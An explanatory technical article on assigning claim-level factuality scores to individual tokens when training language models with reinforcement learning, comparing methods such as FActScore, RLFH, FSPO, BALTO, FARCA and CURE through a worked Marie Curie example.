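# Tracing claim-level factuality scores back to the tokens of a model's response

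## Why a score on a claim has to reach particular tokens

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods, called hallucinations, in otherwise accurate text. Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce them. The model generates responses, a checker scores them, and a training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The checker judges claims, single checkable assertions such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but the training procedure changes the probabilities of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model generates one at a time. Tracing a factuality score to tokens means working out which tokens should become more or less likely because of the verdict on a claim.

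Many training systems give the whole response a single score instead of tracing claim scores back to tokens. This is simpler and does reduce errors, but when a response contains one wrong date, the system treats every word the same, including the words that were right.

### How a model generates a response

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model generates an end-of-text token or the response reaches a length limit. No step in this loop treats a sentence or a fact as a unit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes the loop in reinforcement learning terms, with the prompt plus the tokens generated so far as the state and each new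 token as an action. The policy is the model, which gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is one response sampled during training.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with x for the prompt and yₜ for the token at position t:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

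The sum matters for everything that follows, because each of its terms can carry its own weight in training.

Suppose that a prompt asks for a one-sentence biography of the physicist Marie Curie, and the model generates this: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1912." Real tokenizers split some words into pieces, but it is easier to count each word as one token and to ignore the punctuation. That gives twenty tokens:

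Marie (1) Curie (2) born (3) in (4) Warsaw (5) in (6) 1867 (7) won (8) the (9) Nobel (10) Prize (11) in (12) Physics (13) in (14) 1903 (15) and (16) in (17) Chemistry (18) in (19) 1912 (20)

Only token 20 is wrong. Curie received the Chemistry prize in 1911.

### How a checker splits the response into claims

The usual procedure for checking such a sentence comes from work on evaluation, not training. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to measure how accurate chatbots were when they wrote biographies. They split each response into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked every atomic fact against Wikipedia. The score of a response y is the share that survives:

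f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

They scored units smaller than a sentence because one sentence can mix true and false claims. In biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time, sentences averaged 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. A checker that judges whole sentences must either call such a sentence false or use a label like "partly supported", on which human judges tend to disagree.

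Human annotators first checked responses about 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Human checking cost about $4 per response, which was too expensive to repeat for each new model, so Min and colleagues automated it. One language model splits the response into atomic facts, a search component retrieves Wikipedia passages, and a second language model uses those passages to label each fact true or false. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, calls the splitting step atomic fact generation and the checking step atomic fact validation.

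The definition's limits become more serious once the score is a training target. "Supported" is relative to the chosen source, and the formula assumes that the source does not contradict itself, that nobody could dispute whether it supports a given fact, and that all facts matter equally. The score also measures only precision. A response gets a perfect score if it states just one fact and the source supports it, so a model could raise its score during training by generating less.

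The Curie sentence contains four claims:

| Claim | Assertion | Claim score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | +1 |
| B | Marie Curie was born in 1867 | +1 |
| C | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | +1 |
| D | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912 | −1 |

A signed scale suits training better than a fraction because an update needs a direction. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computes the signed score as 2h − 1, where h is the verifier's support value, between 0 and 1. Full support becomes +1, a neutral judgment 0 and contradiction −1. The Curie sentence scores 3/4 on the FActScore formula, and its mean claim score on the signed scale is 0.5. All four verdicts here are correct, though verifiers do make mistakes.

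Splitting the sentence into claims involves some choice. Another extractor might list "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry" as a fifth, true claim, which would raise the FActScore to 4/5 without any change to the response. The claims are also worded differently from the sentence. Claim D repeats a subject and a verb that the response states only once, well before the word "Chemistry", so its score does not come with token positions.

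### What an update does to one token

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward: the reward of each possible response, weighted by the probability that the model generates it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show how this aim becomes an instruction about tokens. Summing over all possible responses is out of the question, but the identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average that a trainer can estimate from samples:

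∇J = average over sampled responses of [ R(y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

In policy gradient training, the trainer samples a response and finds, for each token, the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely in its context. It then multiplies that direction by the reward R(y) and takes a small step. The token becomes more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

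Suppose that at position 20, after "and in Chemistry in", the model gives "1911" a probability of 0.5, "1912" 0.3 and "1910" 0.2, and then samples "1912". The model computes these probabilities from numbers called logits, one per candidate. If the log-probability of the sampled token has a weight of −1 and the step size is 1, the logit of "1912" falls by one minus its probability, or 0.7. The logits of "1911" and "1910" rise by their own probabilities, 0.5 and 0.2. The new probabilities are about 0.68 for "1911", 0.12 for "1912" and 0.20 for "1910".

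The true year gained probability because the model already favoured it. A penalty on "1912" does not indicate which year is right, and a model that had favoured "1910" would have shifted mostly towards that year. The calculation also treats position 20 in isolation. A real update changes parameters shared by all positions, so changing the probability of one token also affects others.

### Reward, advantage and broadcasting

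A reward is a number that training tries to make large, attached to a response or to a position in it. It works poorly as the multiplier in the formula above because, if all rewards are between 0 and 1, training pushes up the probability of every sampled token, only less strongly for the bad ones. Trainers therefore replace the reward with an advantage, which Shen and colleagues define as the expected return after generating this token in this context, minus the average expected return from the context. Subtracting this average, which acts as a baseline, can remove a lot of noise from the gradient. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all candidate tokens must sum to one.

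Two algorithms differ in how they estimate the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict at each position how much reward is still to come. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics, does without that network, which is typically about as large as the policy. It samples k rollouts for the same prompt, gives each a reward r, and compares them with one another:

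Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … rₖ)) / std(r₁ … rₖ)

In the standard version, every token of rollout i then receives Aᵢ as its advantage, which is called broadcasting. Mishra and colleagues prove that this follows from GRPO's assumptions. If the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the return is the same from every position. The group mean is also a single number, so the advantage doesn't depend on position. It can therefore differ between better and worse rollouts, but not between tokens in the same rollout.

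Suppose the Curie prompt has a group of four rollouts, with the mean claim score as the reward. Two rollouts contain only true claims and earn 1. The Curie sentence and the fourth rollout each have one false claim in four and earn 0.5. The group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantage of the Curie sentence is (0.5 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −1. Broadcasting assigns −1 to all twenty of its tokens, so the update pushes down the nineteen other tokens, including "Warsaw", "1867", "Physics" and "1903", with the same weight as the wrong year, "1912".

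In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the factual part of this update as two sums, one over hallucinated tokens and one over faithful tokens, both multiplied by the same negative advantage. The second sum is harmful because it makes faithful tokens less likely. Suppose that at position 15 the model gives "1903" a probability of 80% and the false years "1901" and "1904" 10% each. A step like the one above lowers "1903" to about 75% and raises each false year to nearly 13%, so the penalty for a wrong Chemistry date makes a wrong Physics date more likely.

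This problem is less severe across a group of rollouts than in a single one. Mishra and colleagues point out that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. If all four rollouts opened with the same seven words, those seven tokens would receive +1, +1, −1 and −1 in identical contexts, and the updates would cancel if the rollouts were of equal length. If the rollouts agreed through token 19, and the two good ones ended in "1911" and the two bad ones in "1912", broadcasting would single out the year without any tracing. But real rollouts soon diverge in wording, and after that the cancellation holds only roughly, over many samples. The problem with broadcasting is therefore better described as noise in the gradient than as a gradient that points the wrong way. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) likewise associates the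 single shared advantage with higher gradient variance.

The comparison within the group has side effects of its own:

- If the other three rollouts had each contained as many false claims as true ones, with a mean claim score of 0, the Curie sentence would have been the best of the four. Its advantage would be about +1.7, and training would make "1912" more likely.
- If it had been the only faulty rollout among eight, its advantage would be about −2.6, on all twenty tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why: when nearly all rollouts for a prompt do equally well, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it inflates the advantage.
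- If all rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

### How few tokens are wrong

How much this matters depends on how errors are spread. Penalizing every token would be about right if faulty responses were mostly false throughout, but in a pilot study by Li and colleagues, hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average and 1.87% of the median response. The study tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions whose answers must rest on numerical evidence supplied with the question. By comparison, the Curie sentence has an unusually high share of error, at one token in twenty, or 5%.

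Yet when the researchers sampled eight rollouts per prompt, 94.7% of these groups contained at least one response with a hallucination. Groups with five or more such responses accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a response in such a group with a single wrong figure gets the same score as one that is largely invented. Any negative advantage for the first response then applies mostly to tokens that contain no error.

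These numbers come from one model on one benchmark that is dense with figures, and "hallucinated" here means unsupported by the supplied documents, not necessarily false. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning that a distilled DeepSeek model generated for 100 questions, each requiring several facts. They compared the verdict on each fact with the credit it would receive if credit were shared across its reasoning step or the whole response. For a substantial portion of the facts, the shared credit had the wrong sign.

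### From segments to tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to tune chatbots in 2023, put one overall reward on the last token of the response. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), published the same year as FActScore, was an early attempt to place rewards more precisely. It divided the response into segments and put a reward on the last token of each. The segments were parts of sentences for irrelevance and repetition, whole sentences for factual errors, and the full response for missing information. A reward model trained on human annotations gave a sentence +1 if it detected no factual error and −1 if it did.

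Wu and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit because two annotators who marked the same error rarely agreed on exactly where it began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained one.

The Curie response is a single sentence, so this scheme puts −1 on its last token, token 20. The reward lands on the incorrect year only because of the word order. If the model had mentioned the Chemistry prize before the Physics prize, the sentence would have ended in "1903", and the −1 would have landed on a correct date. PPO also passes part of a reward back to earlier tokens through its value estimates, so it penalizes the three true claims in the sentence too. Segment rewards reduce the problem in a long response, because a bad sentence no longer lowers the reward for the sentences around it. The problem remains within sentences that mix true and false claims,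 which FActScore found made up 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

Getting from a verdict on claim D to an update on "1912" takes six steps:

1. Extract the claims from the response.
2. Verify each claim against evidence and give it a claim score.
3. Align each claim with the response, that is, find its claim span, the set of token positions that express it.
4. Select the tokens in the span that will carry the score.
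5. Combine the scores where a token belongs to several claims. "Marie" and "Curie" are the subject of all four claims, three true and one false.
6. Convert the result into rewards or advantages and update the policy with PPO or GRPO.

Four published methods cover all or most of this route, and they differ mainly in the later steps. In RLFH (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024, *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*), the policy extracts and judges the claims in its own response, and PPO uses a truthfulness reward placed on the token where each claim ends. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) proposes FSPO, which checks whole sentences of a model's reasoning and reverses the sign of the GRPO advantage on a sentence's tokens wherever that sign conflicts with the verdict. BALTO, which Li and colleagues built on their pilot study, narrows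 each false claim to the few tokens that make it false, gives those tokens an advantage of −1, and spreads an equal total of positive advantage over the tokens of true claims. FARCA, from Xie and colleagues, blends each claim's signed score with the rollout's GRPO advantage, giving the score more weight when the verdict depends on identifiable evidence, and averages the results on tokens that several claims share.

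## Finding a claim's words in the response

Claim extractors rewrite the response. Each claim has to make sense alone because a verifier checks it separately, so the extractor replaces pronouns with names and fills in missing subjects. In an example from the extraction prompt of Wen and colleagues, a response about two magazines includes "It was possibly founded in 1923 by Arthur K. Watson", which becomes two claims, "Arthur's Magazine was possibly founded in 1923" and "Arthur's Magazine was founded by Arthur K. Watson". A text search for either claim finds nothing, because the magazine's name is in the previous sentence and the claim about the founder omits the date.

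The same search fails for all four claims about Marie Curie, because claims A and B contain the word "was", which the response lacks, and claims C and D join a subject at positions 1 and 2 to a verb at position 8. Alignment has to find the positions of a claim's words despite these changes. RLFH compares the claim's words with the response, while FARCA and BALTO have a language model copy out the relevant words. A few systems avoid the problem by keeping each claim tied to its position throughout.

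### Matching words in order

In RLFH, the policy divides its response into sentences and then extracts the claims from each one. Wen and colleagues say that working sentence by sentence yields finer claims and makes them easier to trace back to tokens. Since each claim has a known source sentence, the search for claim D excludes any "Curie" or "in" from another paragraph. The longest common subsequence algorithm then locates the claim in its sentence, and the stricter longest common substring algorithm locates the sentence in the response.

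A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting some of its words and keeping the rest in order. "Marie Curie won 1912" is a subsequence of the Curie sentence. The longest common subsequence of a claim and a sentence is the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed in either. A substring has no gaps, so "won the Nobel Prize" is a substring of the sentence, but "Marie Curie won" is not.

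To compute the longest common subsequence, let L(i, j) be its length for the first i words of the claim and the first j words of the sentence. L is 0 when i or j is 0. Otherwise:

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if claim word i and sentence word j are the same

L(i, j) = max( L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1) ), if they differ

Two equal words extend the best match of everything before them. If the words differ, they cannot both be the last word of the match, so the algorithm drops whichever one costs less. For claim B, "Marie Curie was born in 1867", and the first seven words of the sentence, the table looks like this:

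| | Marie (1) | Curie (2) | born (3) | in (4) | Warsaw (5) | in (6) | 1867 (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curie | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| was | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| born | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1867 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The 5 in the bottom right corner means that five of the claim's six words have a match. Only "was" has none, and the other thirteen words of the sentence are not part of the match. To recover the matched words, the algorithm traces back from that corner and finds "1867" at position 7, "in" at 6, "born" at 3, "Curie" at 2 and "Marie" at 1.

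All ten words of claim D, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", have a match, at positions 1, 2, 8 to 11 and 17 to 20. The gaps are useful because an unbroken span from "Marie" to "1912" would include the birth details and the Physics prize.

The substring search fills a similar table but sets the entry to 0 wherever two words differ, so only unbroken runs of matching words build up. The largest entry marks the end of the longest run. This search suits sentences because the policy should have copied them unchanged. If the policy writes "was awarded" where the response has "won", the longest run shrinks to positions 9 to 20, starting at "the Nobel Prize". Claims A and B then lie outside the matched span.

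### Ambiguous matches and paraphrases

Claim B contains one "in", but the sentence has two between "born" and "1867", at positions 4 and 6. The length is 5 with either. The first "in" of claim D could match position 12, 14 or 17. A reader who knows English picks 6 and 17, but the algorithm uses only word order. A walk back from the end that accepts every match it meets picks the later copies, which are correct here. A scan from the left picks 4 and 12. Preferring later copies doesn't always work, though. In "Curie studied in Paris and taught in Paris", it would match the "Paris" in the claim "Curie studied in Paris" to the second "Paris".

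The effect of a wrong match depends on how the span is used. RLFH puts its reward on the token where the claim ends, so matching the wrong "in" in the middle does no harm. Matching the wrong "Paris" does, because the verdict on where Curie studied would be assigned to the word for where she taught. Wen and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties. LangExtract, a software library that locates extracted text in its source, chooses the shortest span when it falls back on a subsequence search. This rule resolves the Paris example but not claim B, whose two candidate spans both run from position 1 to position 7.

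Paraphrases cause a different failure. If the extractor words claim A as "Curie's birthplace was Warsaw", the only exact match is "Warsaw", or "Curie" and "Warsaw" if the software splits off the possessive ending. The words "born in", which state the relation, don't match anything in the claim. Matching single characters instead of words would add accidental matches, such as the "b" and "r" that "birthplace" shares with "born". RLFH would still assign its reward to "Warsaw" here, because the claim and the phrase end with the same word.

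A change of word order can cause a worse error. The extractor might phrase claim D as "In 1912 Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry". Eight of the ten words still match, but a subsequence must keep the words in order. Because the year now comes first, the span leaves out "1912", the one false word in the response, and RLFH would penalize the correct word "Chemistry" instead.

A minimum match quality would not reliably catch this error. LangExtract applies two thresholds, one for coverage, the share of the extracted words that match, and one for density, the matched words as a share of the stretch they span. The values for the examples so far are close together:

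| Wording of the claim | Coverage | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, "Marie Curie was born in 1867" | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 | right, if "in" goes to position 6 |
| D, "Marie Curie won … in 1912" | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/20 = 0.50 | right, if "in" goes to position 17 |
| D, "In 1912 Marie Curie won …" | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/18 = 0.44 | misses the false word |
| A, "Curie's birthplace was Warsaw" | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1.00 | misses "born in" |

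A coverage threshold strict enough to reject the reordered claim would come close to rejecting claim B as well.

### Having the extractor copy the words

In FARCA, the model that extracts the claims also matches them to the response. For each claim, Xie and colleagues ask GPT-4o to return a self-contained statement for the verifier and a source span for the alignment. The span must be an exact substring of the sentence, and it should be minimal, without subjects or openings that several claims share. One example in the prompt is the sentence "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer", where the span for the claim that she was a physicist is "physicist".

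Following that example, the model might return much shorter spans for the running sentence than subsequence matching finds:

| Claim | Subsequence matching | Minimal source span |
|---|---|---|
| A (Warsaw) | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| B (1867) | 1–3, 6–7 | 6–7 |
| C (Physics, 1903) | 1–2, 8–15 | 8–15 |
| D (Chemistry, 1912) | 1–2, 8–11, 17–20 | 17–20 |

Paraphrase is less of a problem for this approach because a model that has just rewritten "born in Warsaw" as "birthplace" can also copy out the original words. But an exact substring cannot have gaps, so the span of claim D no longer includes "won the Nobel Prize". If Curie had only been nominated, for example, the span would miss the error.

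Xie and colleagues found that repeated names, rewritten pronouns and lists could all produce wrong spans, so they check the model's output with four rules:

- A cursor moves through the sentence from left to right as the procedure places each claim. In "Curie studied in Paris and taught in Paris", a search for "in Paris" on behalf of the later claim starts after the earlier claim's words. This relies on the prompt's instruction to list claims in order of appearance.
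- If the extractor replaced a pronoun or filled in a missing subject, the span must lead back to the original wording. For "Beijing's landmark building is Tiananmen", that is "its landmark building is Tiananmen".
- If several claims share an opening, as in the list of Curie's professions, each keeps its own record of the tokens it covers, so that a later step can combine them.
- If the procedure cannot locate a claim's span in the text, it discards the claim.

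Throughout training, this procedure aligned about 98.3% of the extracted claims. This matching rate counts the claims for which the procedure found some span, whether or not it was the right one, so it does not show that FARCA tracks the source of its claims reliably, as Xie and colleagues suggest. A procedure that assigned every claim to the first word of its sentence would score 100%. Measuring accuracy would require people to mark the words of each claim by hand. If they marked positions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 for claim B and the procedure returned 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, the span would be 80% accurate, but the claim would still count as fully matched. Xie and colleagues report no such comparison, and it would not be easy to make, since Wu and colleagues' annotators rarely agreed on where an error began and ended.

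The rate also leaves out anything GPT-4o failed to extract. The discarded claims, fewer than one in fifty, may not be a random sample, because heavily rewritten claims are presumably harder to locate than those that stay close to the text.

Researchers who estimate a model's uncertainty about each claim also need to know which token probabilities belong to that claim. LM-Polygraph, a library for such estimates, uses a method that falls between those of RLFH and FARCA. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.extract_claims* starts with a list of words for each claim, matches them greedily to the sentence, and takes the tokens that overlap the matched regions. A word list allows gaps, so claim D could keep its distant subject and verb. But greedy matching from the left takes the first copy of a repeated word, which for claim D is the "in" before "Physics". If the words do not match,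 the code skips the claim.

### From characters to tokens

BALTO also has a model copy words from the response, but it starts from less heavily rewritten claims. Li and colleagues prompt their evaluator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to return the sentence that contains the information. For each incorrect sentence, the evaluator also lists the erroneous words as one or more unbroken pieces of the response. For example, it might return the whole Curie sentence and list "1912" as the error. The evaluator does the extraction, checking and copying in a single call. On fifteen samples, asking for the erroneous words increased its running time by 3.0%.

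Language models do not always copy text exactly, so BALTO begins with an exact search for each piece. If that fails, it tries ignoring Markdown formatting, then whitespace, and finally formatting, whitespace and punctuation together, until one search succeeds. For example, if the response prints "1912" in bold and the evaluator copies "in Chemistry in 1912" without the formatting marks, the exact search fails and the second succeeds. All four searches fail if the evaluator paraphrases the response instead of copying it.

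A short piece such as "1912" may occur several times in a long biography, and Li and colleagues describe no rule for choosing among the occurrences. The longer piece "in Chemistry in 1912" would probably occur only once, but three of its words are not wrong.

A text search returns character positions, while training needs token positions. Counting characters from 0, "1912" begins at character 96 of the Curie sentence and ends just before character 100. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), which traces feedback on generated web pages back to tokens, states the usual test. A token that runs from character u up to character v overlaps a region from a up to b when

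u < b and v > a

Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so the token for the year would run from 95 to 100. It passes the test because it starts before 100 and ends after 96. The token for the "in" before it runs from 92 to 95 and fails because it ends before 96. If the tokenizer splits the year into "191" and "2", both tokens pass.

Tokenizers can report these character positions when they encode a text, but different token sequences can spell the same text. The policy may have generated "Warsaw" as two tokens where the tokenizer would produce one, and every later token number would then be off by one. Li and colleagues therefore encode the finished response again and compare the result with the policy's tokens. If the two match, they use the tokenizer's positions. If not, they decode the policy's first token, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and assign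 the text that each step adds to the newest token.

Character positions also allow comparison between models with different tokenizers. In an example from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" after two letters and another after seven, so "token 1" refers to different text in each. Character positions can still be wrong if two programs count differently. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans* uses the example of "café au lait", where "é" is two bytes long. A program that reads a byte position as a character position turns "au lait" into "u lait". The two-byte "ł" in Curie's maiden name, Skłodowska, would cause the same shift in the rest of a biography that mentioned it.

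The systems handle failed searches differently. FARCA discards the claim and its verdict. BALTO penalizes the whole claim if it cannot isolate the erroneous part, and so penalizes some correct words. *Design the Feedback* keeps the response's overall reward and weights all tokens equally, which amounts to broadcasting.

### Claims with known positions

Alignment is difficult because extraction separates a claim's wording from its place in the response. A system can avoid this by cutting the response into pieces without changing the words. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for detecting hallucinated claims, uses a short program to split the response at punctuation marks and stopwords (common function words such as "in"). The program records where each piece begins, so it can always map a piece to its tokens. *SpanUQ* (2026) trains a detector to find spans, defined as contiguous pieces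 of text, and estimate the uncertainty of each.

These pieces are easy to locate but can be hard to check. For example, splitting the Curie sentence before each "in" would produce pieces such as "in 1867", which a verifier can't check without the rest of the sentence. A verifier can check a rewritten claim such as "Marie Curie was born in 1867" on its own, but its words are scattered over the response, which makes them harder to locate.

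In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) get both properties by making the policy write the claims itself. Their method, CURE, trains a model to reason about a question and then write a numbered list of self-contained claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The format marks where each claim begins and ends, so no matching is necessary. The Curie biography would become four lines with 32 words instead of 20. Each line would have its own "Marie Curie", and no token would belong to two claims.

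In its factuality training, CURE uses these positions to apply the reward to the words of the claims and leave out the words and numbers that express confidence. But the reward is one sum for the whole response, in which each true claim adds 0.4 and each false claim subtracts 0.6. With three true claims and one false one, the Curie list would earn 0.6, and all its claim tokens would share the resulting advantage. The known positions would allow a separate advantage for each claim, but Liu and Wang do not compute one.

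The model needs extra training to use this format. Liu and Wang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,987 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward claims for being relevant, verifiable and faithful to the model's reasoning. Before the reinforcement learning, the model could write claims such as "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", which nobody can check without knowing which series it means. In another example, the model mentioned a few metal bands known for fast tempos in its reasoning, then claimed that one of them probably has the fastest song. The position of that claim is certain, but its score gives the model little information about the reasoning behind it.

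After training, a further prompt turns the model's confident claims into ordinary prose, which users read instead of the list. The factuality reward does not cover that prose, so it does not penalize errors introduced in this step.

### Claims without words of their own

Some verdicts have no clear place in the response, however good the matching is. For example, an extractor may list the claim that Curie won two Nobel Prizes, which the Curie sentence implies without using the word "two". Subsequence matching finds "Marie", "Curie", "won" and "Nobel", but not "and in Chemistry", the words that imply a second prize. Li and colleagues include implicit claims among the cases in which BALTO may assign its training signal to the wrong tokens.

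Omissions have no tokens. Curie shared the Physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and a checker might object that the response leaves them out. No word in the sentence is wrong, so the penalty has to go to a larger unit, such as the whole response, as in Wu and colleagues' scheme.

Extractors also omit parts of the response, which then never get a verdict. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a page about the extraction method of the same name, shows claims about inflation in Argentina that leave out the phrase "causing severe economic hardship". No alignment procedure can score those words, because no claim covers them. A claim can also match the source's wording closely but assert something different. In another of the page's examples, the source reports a U.N. finding that contaminated water made residents ill, and the extractor turns this into "The U.N. found contaminated water in Derna,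 Libya". Five of the claim's eight words match in order, but the U.N. had found the link to illness, not the water. To measure such faults, Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* proposes automated tests of coverage and of how well claims stand alone.

RLFH and FARCA extract claims one sentence at a time, so they have trouble with claims that depend on several sentences. A model might write "Curie won the Physics prize in 1903. She won the Chemistry prize nine years later." An extractor that resolves the date produces claim D, with the year 1912, and the verifier rejects it. But "1912" doesn't appear in the response. It is calculated from "1903" in the first sentence and "nine" in the second. The error is "nine", because the Chemistry prize came eight years later. Matching claim D against the second sentence recovers "won", "the" and "Chemistry",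 so the penalty falls on those correct words instead of on "nine".

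## Choosing which tokens of a claim carry its score

Suppose alignment finds the ten tokens of claim D, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", and the verifier scores the claim −1. Only "1912" is wrong; the other nine tokens would also appear in a true sentence about Curie's second prize. Penalizing the whole span would mostly affect correct tokens, but penalizing only some of them could miss "1912".

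### Four places to put the score

FSPO applies one verdict to every token in a sentence. Li and Ng ask a language model whether the evidence entails each sentence, contradicts it, or does neither, and they count asides such as "Wait" as neutral. This needs no claim extraction or alignment. But a source that dates the Chemistry prize to 1911 contradicts the Curie sentence, so the verdict would count against all twenty of its tokens, even though fifteen of them express true claims.

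Xie and colleagues' FARCA applies a claim's score to every token in its span. Claim D's span has ten tokens, so nine correct tokens are penalized along with the wrong one. FARCA's shorter source span, "in Chemistry in 1912", reduces the number of correct tokens penalized to three.

RLFH puts the score on the token that contains the claim's last character. The four claims in the Curie sentence end in "Warsaw", "1867", "1903" and "1912", so each reward lands on a word specific to its claim. PPO then carries part of the reward back to earlier tokens. The rule works here because English sentences often put new information last. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a response gives Alan Turing's birth year as 1911 and calls him American. The claims "Turing was born in 1911" and "Turing was American" both end with the mistake. But if the Curie response had ended "and in 1912 in Chemistry", RLFH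 would penalize "Chemistry" instead of the incorrect "1912".

BALTO also penalizes only "1912", but it selects "1912" by content rather than position. Li and colleagues have the evaluator identify the words that make the claim false.

| Tokens that carry the score | Method | Penalized for claim D | Correct words penalized | If the response ended "and in 1912 in Chemistry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | FSPO | 1–20 | 19 | 19 correct words and "1912" |
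| Whole span | FARCA, if it used the ten-token span | 1–2, 8–11, 17–20 | 9 | 9 correct words and "1912" |
| End of the claim | RLFH | 20 | 0 | "Chemistry" only |
| Erroneous part | BALTO | 20 | 0 | "1912" only |

Counting correct words overstates the harm of penalizing larger units. In the single-token calculation for "1912", a penalty lowered the sampled token's logit by one minus its probability. After "Nobel", a model might give "Prize" a probability of 0.99, so the same penalty would lower its logit by only 0.01. If "Chemistry" had a probability of 0.6, its logit would fall by 0.4. The harm falls mostly on correct words that had likely alternatives, and in factual text those are often the names, fields and dates that training should protect.

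### How BALTO isolates the error

BALTO's evaluator first finds the passage in the reference documents that corresponds to a sentence and writes a short comparison. It then lists the sentence's erroneous words, where the error may be a wrong entity, number, date, attribute or relation. Its instructions are to mark the smallest pieces that contain the error and to avoid marking entire sentences. For example, in the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" receives the penalty.

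Let c be the set of token positions in a claim and e the part of c that the evaluator marks as wrong. Li and colleagues give each token t one of three labels:

- −1, if t is in the erroneous part e of a false claim
- +1, if t is in a true claim and not in the erroneous part of any false one
- 0, otherwise

The correct words of a false claim therefore get 0 unless a true claim also uses them. When BALTO can't reliably isolate the error, it penalizes the whole claim by setting e = c. Li and colleagues don't say how they decide when this applies or how often it happens, so the share of BALTO's penalties that falls on whole claims is unknown.

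If the evaluator returns the Curie sentence as four claims, three of them true, "1912" gets −1, tokens 1 to 15 get +1, and "and in Chemistry in" gets 0. If it returns the whole sentence as one incorrect item, "1912" still gets −1, but the other nineteen tokens get 0. Finding the exact error avoids penalizing correct words, but true claims can get positive scores only if the response is split into claims.

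### Why true claims keep their whole span

BALTO narrows the set of tokens that carry the score for false claims but not for true ones, because a "supported" verdict gives more information than a "contradicted" one. Claim C is true only if the person, the prize, the field and the year all fit together, so a "supported" verdict covers all four parts. A "contradicted" verdict on claim D means only that at least one part doesn't fit. If each of four parts could independently be right or wrong, there would be sixteen combinations, and "contradicted" would rule out only the one in which every part is right. The evaluator has to do further work to find out which of the other fifteen applies.

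A true claim's span also includes words such as "the" and "in", which state no fact. Rewarding them has little effect because the model was already almost certain to generate them, which is also why penalizing "Prize" has little effect.

### The cost of penalizing whole claims

Li and colleagues tested the narrower penalty by training Qwen3-8B with and without it on the financial questions of FinLLM-Eval. They measured faithfulness as the share of test responses without a hallucinated claim, and informativeness as the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same question. They multiplied the two to get a quality score, the Q-Score.

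| Tokens penalized in a false claim | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous part only | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6% |
| Whole claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6% |

The model trained on whole-claim penalties became less informative because the penalties also fell on correct words, which trained it to write fewer of them. It also made false claims in more of its responses, possibly because lowering the probability of a correct figure raises the probability of incorrect ones, as in the earlier calculation for "1903".

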